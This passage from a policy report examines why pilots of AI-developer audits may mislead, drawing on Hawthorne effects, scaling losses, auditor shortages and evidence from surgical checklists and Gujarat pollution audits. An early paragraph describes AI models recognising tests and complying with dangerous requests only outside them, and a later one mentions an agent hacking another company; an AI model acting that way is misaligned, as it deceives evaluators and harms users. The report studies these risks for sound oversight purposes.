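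Auditors may also change their behaviour. Berkhout and colleagues define the effect to include the people running a study, who often have extra training, feel part of a project and follow up their cases with unusual care. An auditor in a pilot may spend three days on test records that they would review in an afternoon in an ordinary year, particularly if the pilot's success would create a market for audits.

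AI models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. A model might refuse a dangerous request in an obvious test but comply with the same request in ordinary use. An auditor could then run every test correctly and still overstate how safe the model is for users. A rise in test scores during a pilot would not prove that the models had become safer, because they might have only become better at recognising tests.

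### Reactions in the comparison group, and novelty

Companies not selected for audit in a pilot's lottery also know about the study. Some may try to show that they do just as well without an auditor, which researchers call the John Henry effect. Others may copy what the audited companies do. Suppose that companies would have ten incidents a year without a pilot and that audits reduce this to six. If the unaudited companies also improve, to eight, the evaluator will measure a reduction of two incidents a year, even though the audits prevented four.

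The hospital study may contain an example. During the sessions, staff in the rooms next to the observed ones used the dispensers 3.1 times per patient per hour, compared with 2.6 in the observed rooms on ordinary days. The rooms may have differed for other reasons, but an evaluator who had only the neighbouring rooms for comparison would have estimated the effect of observation at 0.8 uses per patient per hour instead of 1.3.

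Berkhout and colleagues began their review because of a similar puzzle. They had run a trial in French general practices to see whether posters and pamphlets in waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose by about 3 per cent in both trial groups, so the posters and pamphlets seemed to have no effect. But it fell by 2.4 per cent in the district as a whole, so something had apparently set all the practices in the trial apart from the rest of the district. It could have been attention, or the kind of practice that agrees to join a trial. The researchers needed the district's vaccination records to see this difference, because comparing the two trial groups with each other could not reveal it.

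The evidence on novelty is thinner. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies and found that 15 per cent of participants said they had changed their behaviour because of a camera. Six studies reported that people became more comfortable and reacted less the longer they were on camera, but all six relied on self-reports. The review by McCambridge and colleagues is consistent with this, since only two of its 19 studies showed any effect after more than six months. Neither review separates the novelty of being watched from the novelty of a new programme. It is still reasonable to expect a company to assign its best engineers to its first audit but, by the fifth, to assign whoever is available.

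### Planning for the permanent rule

Companies may also behave differently in a pilot because of what they expect to happen afterward. Suppose a government chooses AI developers by lottery and audits them for one year, and each has to show the auditor the results of certain safety tests. A developer can pay contractors $5 million a year to run the tests, or build its own safety team for $6 million plus $2 million a year to run it. If it expects to need the tests for only one year, the contractors are cheaper, at $5 million against $8 million. If it expects to need them for five years, the team is cheaper, at $16 million against $25 million.

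Let p be the probability, in the developer's own view, that audits become compulsory for the four years after the pilot. If it builds the team at once, it expects to spend 8 + 8p million dollars. If it uses contractors for the pilot and builds the team only if a mandate follows, it expects to spend 5 + 14p. Building at once is the cheaper plan when

8 + 8p < 5 + 14p, or p > 0.5.

Suppose the contractors' tests reduce incidents by 10 per cent, while a permanent team, which can change how the company builds its models, reduces them by 30 per cent. If every developer thinks a mandate is unlikely, they all hire contractors. The pilot correctly measures a 10 per cent fall, and the government may drop a policy that would have achieved 30 per cent. A pilot could also overestimate a mandate's effect if a developer moved product engineers to safety work for a year, at a pace it would never sustain.

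Chemla and Hennessy (2016), in *The Paradox of Policy-Relevant RCTs and Natural Experiments*, worked out the general argument. In their model a government tries out a limit on pollution at a random half of companies, and each company decides how much to invest in the light of the rules it expects later. Let b be the yearly profit that a unit of capital earns from being free of the limit, r the interest rate, δ the share of capital that wears out each year and 1/λ the average length of the trial in years. Being free of the limit permanently is worth b/(r + δ) per unit of capital. Being free of it only during the trial is worth b/(r + δ + λ). With an interest rate of 5 per cent, wear of 10 per cent and a one-year trial, the ratio of the two is

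0.15 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.13,

so the trial gives companies only about 13 per cent of the incentive that a permanent rule would.

An analyst who knows how long the trial lasts can allow for that, but it is harder to allow for what companies expect afterwards. Because of the lottery, both groups have the same expectations on average. Chemla and Hennessy show that the effects of these expectations cancel out when the analyst subtracts one group's investment from the other's only if investing has no fixed cost, companies can resell what they bought at the price they paid, and the cost of adjustment rises with the square of the amount invested. A safety team doesn't meet these conditions, because the company cannot recover what it spent on recruitment. In one of their examples, companies know that the results of a one-year trial will decide the permanent rule. An analyst who assumes that they expect a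 return to the old rule estimates an effect of 0.70 when the true effect is 1.0. The published version, *Rational expectations and the paradox of policy-relevant natural experiments* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2020), adds that an estimate can even have the wrong sign.

This error arises only when the government is willing and able to act on the results, which is the paradox in the title. If companies believe that officials will ignore a pilot, the pilot does not change what they expect. The argument is sound as theory, but Chemla and Hennessy did not measure the error in any real pilot. The error may be small where companies can reverse their response to a rule quickly and cheaply.

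The companies in the model don't try to influence the result, because each is too small to affect it, but a leading AI developer is large enough to do so. In a pilot with six participants, one that opposed a mandate could make audits look slow and expensive by taking weeks to produce each document. Financial firms raised a similar worry when the SEC, the American markets regulator, planned a pilot of limits on stock-exchange fees. The pilot was to last one year, or two if the SEC extended it. Supporters of that timetable argued that firms would be less tempted to wait for the pilot to end or to distort its results. A federal court struck down the rule in 2020, before that argument could be tested.

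Frontier AI developers that meet the Illinois law's criteria already know that its audits begin in 2028, and the federal bill would require more of the largest developers. In the example above, they would put p close to 1 and start building a team now. If their safety records improve during 2027, the voluntary accord may get credit for preparations that companies made for the Illinois audits.

### When attention counts as an effect

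Audits are meant to make companies pay attention, so the evaluator should count that attention as an effect of the regime if the mandate would sustain it. If a company runs its missing safety tests each February because an auditor comes each March, the evaluator should count the tests, because the mandate will produce the same behaviour every year. If the company ran them because government researchers called every month of the pilot, counting them is an error, because the benefit will end when the calls do.

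The same figure can therefore be right for one regime and wrong for another. A hospital that planned to station an observer in every room all day could reasonably hope for 70 per cent compliance with its hand-cleaning rules, while one that planned a single inspection a year should expect closer to 53 per cent. Before a pilot starts, its organisers should write down how often auditors would visit under the mandate, how long they would stay and who would read their reports, so that any additional contact can be identified as part of the study.

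### Keeping attention effects out of the estimate

Drug trials deal with this problem by giving some patients a placebo, so that nobody knows who has the real treatment. A company always knows whether it has an auditor, so evaluators have to use other methods. *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* (Harris, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of blinding participants as one weakness of regulatory pilots.

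Evaluators can measure without warning. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education*, a 2026 tutorial, describes an assessment in which people posed as ordinary patients. Clinicians screened only 15 per cent of patients for depression, and 5 per cent of clinicians cleaned their hands before an examination. Without matching announced visits, these figures do not show how much clinicians would have changed their behaviour if they had known they were being observed, but they are probably closer to ordinary practice than figures from announced visits would be. A trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, used unannounced backchecks on the auditors' readings. In AI, an evaluator could ask for the release records from a randomly chosen past week, when it is too late to run a missing test.

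Records that a company keeps for its own purposes, such as deployment logs, security alerts and customer complaints, are harder to embellish than reports written for the pilot. This advantage may shrink once engineers learn that evaluators read the records, so it helps to collect the same kinds of records from the years before the pilot was announced.

An evaluator can remove the effect of contact with researchers by giving the comparison group the same contact without the audit. Suppose companies left alone have ten incidents a year, companies that only have monthly research interviews have nine, and companies with both interviews and audits have six. The audited companies have four fewer incidents than those left alone, but three fewer than those that only had interviews. Three is the better forecast of the reduction under a mandate without interviews, as long as the interviews do not also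 make the audits work better. If managers fix faults faster because a researcher will ask about them next month, the evaluator also needs a group with audits and no interviews.

Education researchers have long used comparison groups of this kind. Adair, Sharpe and Huynh (1989), in *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments*, found 86 studies that tried to match control groups to treated groups on the attention pupils or teachers received, the time and effort they spent, or their awareness of being in an experiment. In the 38 studies they could pool, the matched control groups did 0.01 standard deviations better than groups left alone, with a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.08. The programmes being studied had an average effect of 0.20 standard deviations. In classrooms, the extra contact made almost no difference. It may matter more to a company that fears a regulator, and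 giving the comparison group the same contact costs little compared with an audit.

Following companies for longer helps with both novelty and anticipation, but only partly. In the pollution model, a trial lasting five years on average would still give companies only 43 per cent of the incentive of a permanent rule. A government could do better by promising pilot companies a fixed rule for a long period, whatever the results. In the example of the safety team, a guarantee of five years of audits makes the team the cheaper choice from the start. Chemla and Hennessy suggest such a commitment. They also consider hiding the link between the trial and later policy, but recognise that this would raise ethical concerns. Under the guarantee, the government must keep auditing these companies even if the audits prove useless, and must leave the comparison group unaudited for the same period, which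 few legislators would accept after a serious incident.

Finally, evaluators can keep measuring after the pilot ends, but they need a comparison group for this too. When the first round of Hawthorne experiments stopped in the spring of 1925, output in the three rooms fell. The decline was probably seasonal, because output fell again the following summer, including in the two rooms that had not been part of the second round. Without those two rooms, an evaluator could have attributed the first decline to the workers missing the attention. If the audits and the research interviews end on the same day and incidents then rise, nobody can tell which had kept them down. An evaluator who ends the interviews first and continues the audits for another year can see how much of the improvement lasts with audits alone.

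## Why do effects shrink when a scheme is extended to everyone?

A mandate can achieve less than its pilot even if the volunteers were typical and nobody behaved differently because researchers were watching. When a programme has a smaller effect at full scale than in a small trial, economists call the fall a voltage drop. John List popularised the term in a 2022 book, by analogy with the voltage lost along an electric cable. In *Will It Scale?* (2024), Omar Al-Ubaydli and List trace such falls to five causes. The trial's result may have been a statistical fluke. The trial may have involved unrepresentative people or taken place in an unrepresentative situation. The programme may have side effects on outsiders that go unnoticed until it grows. It may also depend on staff or materials that become scarce once everyone needs them.

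Voltage drops seem to be common. According to ANU's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'*, a summary of a 2024 paper, between 50 and 90 per cent of programmes have one. That range is too wide to help much in predicting how any one programme will do, so an evaluator has to work out which of the causes apply to AI audits.

### Effects that were never there

D.A.R.E., an American programme, aimed to help schoolchildren resist drugs. An early study in Honolulu found that it worked and put the chance of a false positive at 2 per cent. The government expanded the programme, and later studies found that it did not work.

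That 2 per cent is easy to misread. It is the chance that a useless programme would produce such a good result, which is different from the chance that the programme is useless. To get the second figure, an evaluator also needs the prior, meaning the probability before the study that the programme works, and the study's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. After a positive result, the probability that the programme works is

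(power × prior) / (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 policy ideas work, and researchers test them all with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. If their tests have 80 per cent power, they correctly identify 80 of the good ideas but also approve 45 of the 900 useless ones, so 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64 per cent, are true. At 30 per cent power, they identify 30 good ideas and still approve 45 useless ones, so the share falls to 40 per cent. If a government then adopted every idea with a positive result, most of them would not work.

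These figures depend heavily on the prior, the share of ideas that work, which nobody knows for AI audits. If half of the ideas worked, 94 per cent of positive results would be true at 80 per cent power, and 86 per cent at 30 per cent power. Repeating the study makes the prior matter less. With the original prior of 10 per cent, a second positive result from an independent study would raise the chance that the effect is real from 64 to 97 per cent at 80 per cent power, and from 40 to 80 per cent at 30 per cent power.

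Low statistical power also inflates the estimated effects of policies that do work, because an estimate from a small study is statistically significant only when it happens to be large. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the published estimates will be larger, on average, than the effects governments can achieve.

The best evidence that effects shrink at scale comes from nudge units, government teams that try to influence behaviour with reminders, simpler forms and reworded letters. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American units. The nudges in journals raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the units' nudges by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication,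 made worse by low statistical power. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the units relied more on letters and emails.

In DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper, the typical treated group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the units' trials. A trial with 484 treated people needed an effect of at least 6.3 points to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In such a trial, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 1.4 points, every significant positive result would exaggerate it at least threefold. DellaVigna and Linos also estimate, imprecisely, that academics wrote up and published only about one in ten of the trials with no significant result, whereas the units kept a record of every trial.

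This study compares two sets of trials and does not follow one programme as it grows. The units were not repeating the journals' experiments, so the figures do not mean that a nudge with an effect of 8.7 points in a small trial will have an effect of 1.4 in a large one. They better show how far published results can mislead. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the average effect in the units' trials, the median answer was 4 points. The median among those who worked with nudges professionally was 1.95.

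AI pilots could mislead legislators in the same way. Suppose five states each tried a useless audit regime, in studies with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The chance that at least one state would find a benefit is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, and that state would be the most likely to publicise its pilot. Governments can guard against this by registering each pilot before it starts and publishing the result whatever it is.

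### The same contract under a different employer

A real effect can also shrink because early participants respond more than later ones, as Opower's did. Even similar participants may respond differently when another organisation runs the programme.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a direct test of this. Trials in several developing countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on temporary contracts, at lower pay than civil servants. Kenya's government planned to do the same nationally. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. Schools in two of the groups each received a contract teacher on identical terms, managed by the charity World Vision in one group and by the government in the other. The third group received none.

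Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, but the effect in the government's schools was indistinguishable from zero. A lottery decided which organisation ran the scheme at each school, so this result is much stronger evidence about the effect of delivery than the comparison of nudge trials. Measured differences between the teachers explained little of the gap.

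The reasons for the gap are less certain. The government's plan to hire 18,000 contract teachers provoked the national teachers' union, which demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues think the dispute made the government's contract teachers doubt that they had to perform well to keep their jobs. These teachers also waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays showed smaller gains. Their schools had fewer monitoring visits too, but the number of visits was not significantly linked to results.

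The ministry hired the 18,000 teachers in October 2010, four months after the trial began and before the findings were available. The best version of the scheme combined higher pay with training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers, and it raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations. That figure is rough because only 16 schools tried the combination. The government did not use this combination in the national programme.

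An AI pilot could have a similar problem if its auditors worked under better conditions than a mandate would guarantee. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, had begun to get "employee-like access" at the company. An auditor under the Illinois Act might instead have to read documents on the developer's premises, with limits on note-taking. METR's findings at Anthropic will not show how much an auditor could find with only the access that Illinois requires.

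The timing of testers' access also matters. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, an evaluator that would benefit from wider access, argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, another AI company. A pilot that gave testers access throughout development would therefore be a poor guide to a mandate that allowed only a last-minute test.

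### The surgical checklist

A surgical checklist is a fuller example of a promising trial followed by a disappointing mandate. The World Health Organization (WHO) designed a 19-item safety checklist for surgical teams to complete for each patient. In a before-and-after study published in 2009, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after teams began using the list, and complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain started a national programme within weeks, and hospitals in England and Wales had until February 2010 to adopt the list, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*.

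Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals introduced its checklist with three months afterwards. The risk of death, adjusted for the kinds of patient and operation, went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent (odds ratio 0.91, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. The province's hospitals reported compliance of at least 98 per cent after June 2010.

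The fall in deaths in the 2009 study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.53, well outside Ontario's interval. The Ontario results therefore rule out an effect that large, at least in those hospitals and in the first months of use. A smaller benefit remains possible, because the interval includes a fall of up to 20 per cent in the odds of death. Even the measured difference of 0.06 percentage points, if the checklist caused it, would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the later period.

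The effect may have been so much smaller because reported compliance hid careless use. The reports counted the operations in which a hospital's own coordinator, often a nurse, judged the checklist complete. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where, after the checklist became compulsory, staff completed it in full for just 39 per cent of operations. Only patients whose checklist was complete were much less likely to die than patients before the change. That does not prove that completing the list saved them, because staff may skip items in the most urgent cases.

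Ontario also did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks.

Ontario may also have had less harm to prevent. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a summary by an American health agency, notes that Ontario's death and complication rates before the checklist were similar to those in earlier studies after the checklist was introduced. The death rate was 0.71 per cent in Ontario before the checklist and 0.8 per cent in the 2009 study after it. Complication rates are harder to compare because Ontario's came from administrative records, which are less reliable than a review of patients' charts.

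Finally, the 2009 study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, and the hospitals knew that researchers were studying them. The Ontario study had no control group either, but Urbach and colleagues argue that surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made the checklist look better than it was. They also show that results from a single hospital could easily be misleading. Six of the 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing a checklist, and three had significantly more. If only the six that improved had published their results, the checklist would have seemed effective.

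Lucian Leape objected to the Ontario study in an editorial published with it. He argued that a checklist works only if hospitals adapt it to local conditions, train their staff and involve the whole team, and he recommended funding local efforts instead of imposing a mandate. Atul Gawande, a co-author of the 2009 study, criticised the Ontario study's methods. Urbach and colleagues found much the same results when they tried periods longer and shorter than three months, which addresses the possible criticism that three months is too short.

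Results were better in Scotland, where the checklist was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths around surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, takes this figure from a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues of all admissions to Scottish acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014. Mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals began introducing the checklist and by 0.069 points a year while they were introducing it. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the study could not separate its effect from that of the other measures.

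Results elsewhere have varied. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports a 62 per cent reduction in deaths with a checklist adapted for heart surgery. It also cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23.3 per cent, and an Italian one in which deaths over 90 days fell by 27 per cent but deaths over 30 days did not change. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent pattern. In one American study that included team training, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent but deaths did not fall, so training may help but does not guarantee fewer deaths.

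The most plausible reading is that the checklist has some benefit, which depends on how teams use it, and that the 2009 figure was too high to use as a forecast. An AI regulator that tracked only whether audits were completed would, like Ontario's ministry, have excellent compliance figures and little idea whether the work behind them was any good.

### Effects on companies outside the pilot

A spillover is a programme's effect on people outside it. List and colleagues gave some Uber users in Seattle a $5 coupon. These users took more rides than people without coupons, and the extra earnings offset the discount. When more riders received coupons, there were not enough drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and overall demand fell.

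Audits could push misuse from one company to another. Suppose that two developers' models are each involved in 10 incidents a year, and that an audit leads one developer to add safeguards that block four of them. If three of the four attackers switch to the other developer, the counts become 6 and 13. Comparing the two developers suggests that the audit prevented seven incidents, but the total fell by only one.

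A mandate covering both developers would stop attackers from switching between them, but some might move to a company that the law exempts, such as one below the Illinois revenue threshold. Spillovers can also be useful, since an auditor who finds a fault at one developer may know to look for it at the next, and this benefit would grow as audits spread. An evaluator should therefore count incidents across the industry, including at companies in neither pilot group.

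### Too few auditors

Al-Ubaydli and List illustrate how supply costs rise with scale using the example of Saudi Arabia, which has considered teaching Chinese to all schoolchildren. A small trial could employ the few local teachers who know Chinese, while a national programme would probably have to pay teachers to move there from abroad. AI audits face the same difficulty in finding enough qualified people.

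*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reported that nobody can say exactly how many qualified auditors there are, partly because no standard exists for a rigorous audit. The number who can assess the most advanced models appears to be small. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial site's version of a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the shortage was of talent, not money. METR announced that month that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in half a year.

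*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that six METR staff are to have employee-like access under an arrangement announced in October. If each of the six signatories of the White House accord wanted a team of that size, METR would need 36 people, one more than it employed in August. The same organisations already serve several developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR is also among four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Even before the accord, METR was struggling to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments requested, according to a statement quoted in *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom).

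Other organisations can do part of the work. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. But a large consulting firm may have many people who can check a company's paperwork and few who can judge the quality of a biological-weapons test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because a role without a matching expert "can't be audited".

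Rules on independence further shrink the pool of evaluators. People who have worked at a leading developer often know best how to test its models, but critics may doubt their impartiality. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. A government that excluded everyone with ties to the industry might gain independence but lose much of the expertise it needs.

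The severity of the shortage depends on what a mandate requires. Annual compliance audits like those in Illinois would mean six assignments a year for six developers. A Massachusetts bill described by Irwin would add an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk for each developer roughly every four months, raising the total to about 24. These evaluations would also be harder than the audits, because the assessor would have to judge how dangerous a model is as well as whether the company kept its promises.

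If the law requires an audit and good auditors are scarce, something has to give. Fees may rise, which at first would mostly move the same experts from one client to another. Audit firms may also hire less experienced people, spend fewer days on each company or agree to examine less. Suppose that a pilot uses only experts, who find 50 per cent of the faults that the standard covers, while novices find 20 per cent. If half the auditors under a mandate are novices with equal workloads, the average falls to 35 per cent. With the other invented figures from the four-step example of how audits prevent harm, the share of harmful faults that the regime neutralises becomes

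0.7 × 0.35 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07,

or about one in 15, compared with one in 11 in the pilot. Every company would still have a completed audit.

No mandate for audits of frontier AI developers has taken effect, so nobody has measured how much audit quality would fall under one. The White House accord sets no minimum for that quality. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may conduct an assessment or what counts as independence, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

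A shortage of auditors may ease with time. A mandate guarantees demand, which gives firms a reason to train people, and auditors should improve with practice. However, Irwin reports that training may take longer than many people expect. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill under which the government would do some assessments while independent auditors build capacity. A phased start would also help evaluators, who could compare the quality of early and later audits before the requirement applied to every company.

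### Testing the version that people will get

Al-Ubaydli and List recommend designing a trial around the conditions expected at full scale. An ordinary "A/B" test compares no programme with the programme at its best. They propose adding an "option C", in which the programme runs under the constraints it would face if everyone had to use it. The designers first imagine the finished policy and ask why it might fail, then build those difficulties into the trial.

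When List and colleagues tested a new curriculum at a preschool near Chicago, they hired the kind of teachers who would normally apply to work in such a district, including a few outstanding ones. Thousands of schools could not recruit only outstanding teachers, so the researchers tested whether the curriculum worked with teachers of varying ability. A smart thermostat from Opower and Honeywell, by contrast, failed to deliver its promised energy savings because most customers undid the energy-saving settings. A test with the settings customers actually chose would have revealed the problem before the launch.

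For AI audits, option A would be no audit, and option B an audit by leading experts with employee-like access and as much time as they wanted. Option C would use auditors picked at random from everyone who met the law's minimum qualifications. They would have the budget, deadline and access that the law was likely to provide, and the developer would choose and pay them if the law allowed that. (To keep the random selection, the organisers could offer each developer a randomly drawn shortlist.)

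Suppose that companies average ten incidents a year with no audit (option A), six with the expert audit (B) and eight with the ordinary one (C). A pilot that tested only A and B would find a reduction of four incidents per company, when the government should expect two. The gap between B and C shows how much the government might gain by paying for better training or requiring more access. Also, if the pilot left out B and C failed, nobody could tell whether audits were a bad idea or badly done. In Kenya, the charity's success showed that contract teachers could work and that the problem was how the government ran the scheme.

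The extra group costs money, and Al-Ubaydli and List admit that larger trials may favour famous researchers at rich institutions. A more basic obstacle in frontier AI is that splitting six developers into three groups would leave only two in each. A government could instead send an expert team and an ordinary team to the same company, without letting them confer, and compare the faults they found. This would measure how much accuracy is lost by using ordinary teams, but not how that loss affects harm.

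Some conditions are almost impossible to reproduce in a small trial. A pilot can limit auditors to the hours a mandate would allow, but it cannot make every developer compete to hire them in the same year. It also cannot easily provoke the political resistance a national law might meet. The Kenyan trial captured some of that resistance only because the government expanded the programme while the trial was running.

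## Have audits and inspections reduced harm in other fields?

Audits and inspections have reduced harm in at least two other fields, pollution control and workplace safety, although few studies are strong enough to show it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories polluted less after researchers stopped them from choosing their own auditors and began checking the auditors' work. In the United States, random workplace inspections cut injuries by about 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the study and the method. The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades prevent food poisoning is much weaker now that other researchers have examined more years of data, though it once looked just as good.

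### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year to measure pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a financial reason to please the factory rather than tell the regulator the truth. To limit this problem, the court that set up the system barred audit firms from serving a factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

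These safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. According to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their trial covered all 473 small and medium-sized factories subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, so it did not depend on volunteers. A lottery put 233 of them under the new system. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then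 checked a random 20 per cent of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

(auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of the backcheck readings,

and averaged the results for each auditor. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the engineers agreed, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

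To measure accuracy under the old system, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of the other 240 factories without telling the auditors. The engineers found that 56 per cent of readings were within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported 85 per cent, so about 29 per cent of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The auditors' figures for soot and dust from boilers were especially suspicious. The auditors reported that 73 per cent of factories were just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

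The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the drop. These firms knew where to expect backchecks, which probably explains part of the change, but a mandate could include backchecks too.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups, including those that had never filed an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. For organic waste in water, measured at factories whose waste received no further treatment elsewhere, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. The share of readings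 within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

The pollution result is less certain than the accuracy result. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also very high.

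Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even when its pollution was reported honestly.

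About 30 per cent of factories filed no audit in a typical year, even though they could be closed for it. Some disputed that the rule applied to them. Among the factories that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because under the old system the dirtiest factories tended not to file. An evaluation of an AI mandate should likewise measure outcomes at every company the law covers, including those that skip the audit.

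### What the Gujarat trial compared

Every factory in the trial was legally required to have an audit, so the trial compared two audit systems and had no group without audits. If Y is a factory's pollution, the trial estimated

Y(new audits) − Y(old audits),

while a government deciding whether to require audits at all needs Y(new audits) − Y(no audits). Suppose that a factory would emit 100 units without audits, 95 with the old kind and 80 with the new. The trial would find a fall of 15 units, when the full effect of good audits was 20. If the old audits achieved nothing, which is plausible since the regulator barely used them, the two effects would be the same. The trial would overstate the full effect if the old audits had increased pollution by giving dirty factories a clean record to hide behind.

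The trial also cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory under the new system got the whole package. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A higher fee without backchecks, for example, might simply have gone into the auditors' pockets. (A trial can separate the parts by giving different combinations to different groups.)

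Pollution reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy. But the timing of that change was not random, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after an unexpected backcheck.

The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections, again assigned by lottery. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the project, found in a preliminary analysis that raising inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This estimate is too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do, but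 it does show that finding more violations need not lead to much less pollution.

### Random workplace inspections

Workplace inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident. That alone can make inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison can make a useless inspection look effective.

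California's workplace-safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 others, matching each inspected firm with the firm closest in size in the same industry and region. Inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury claims cost 26 per cent less.

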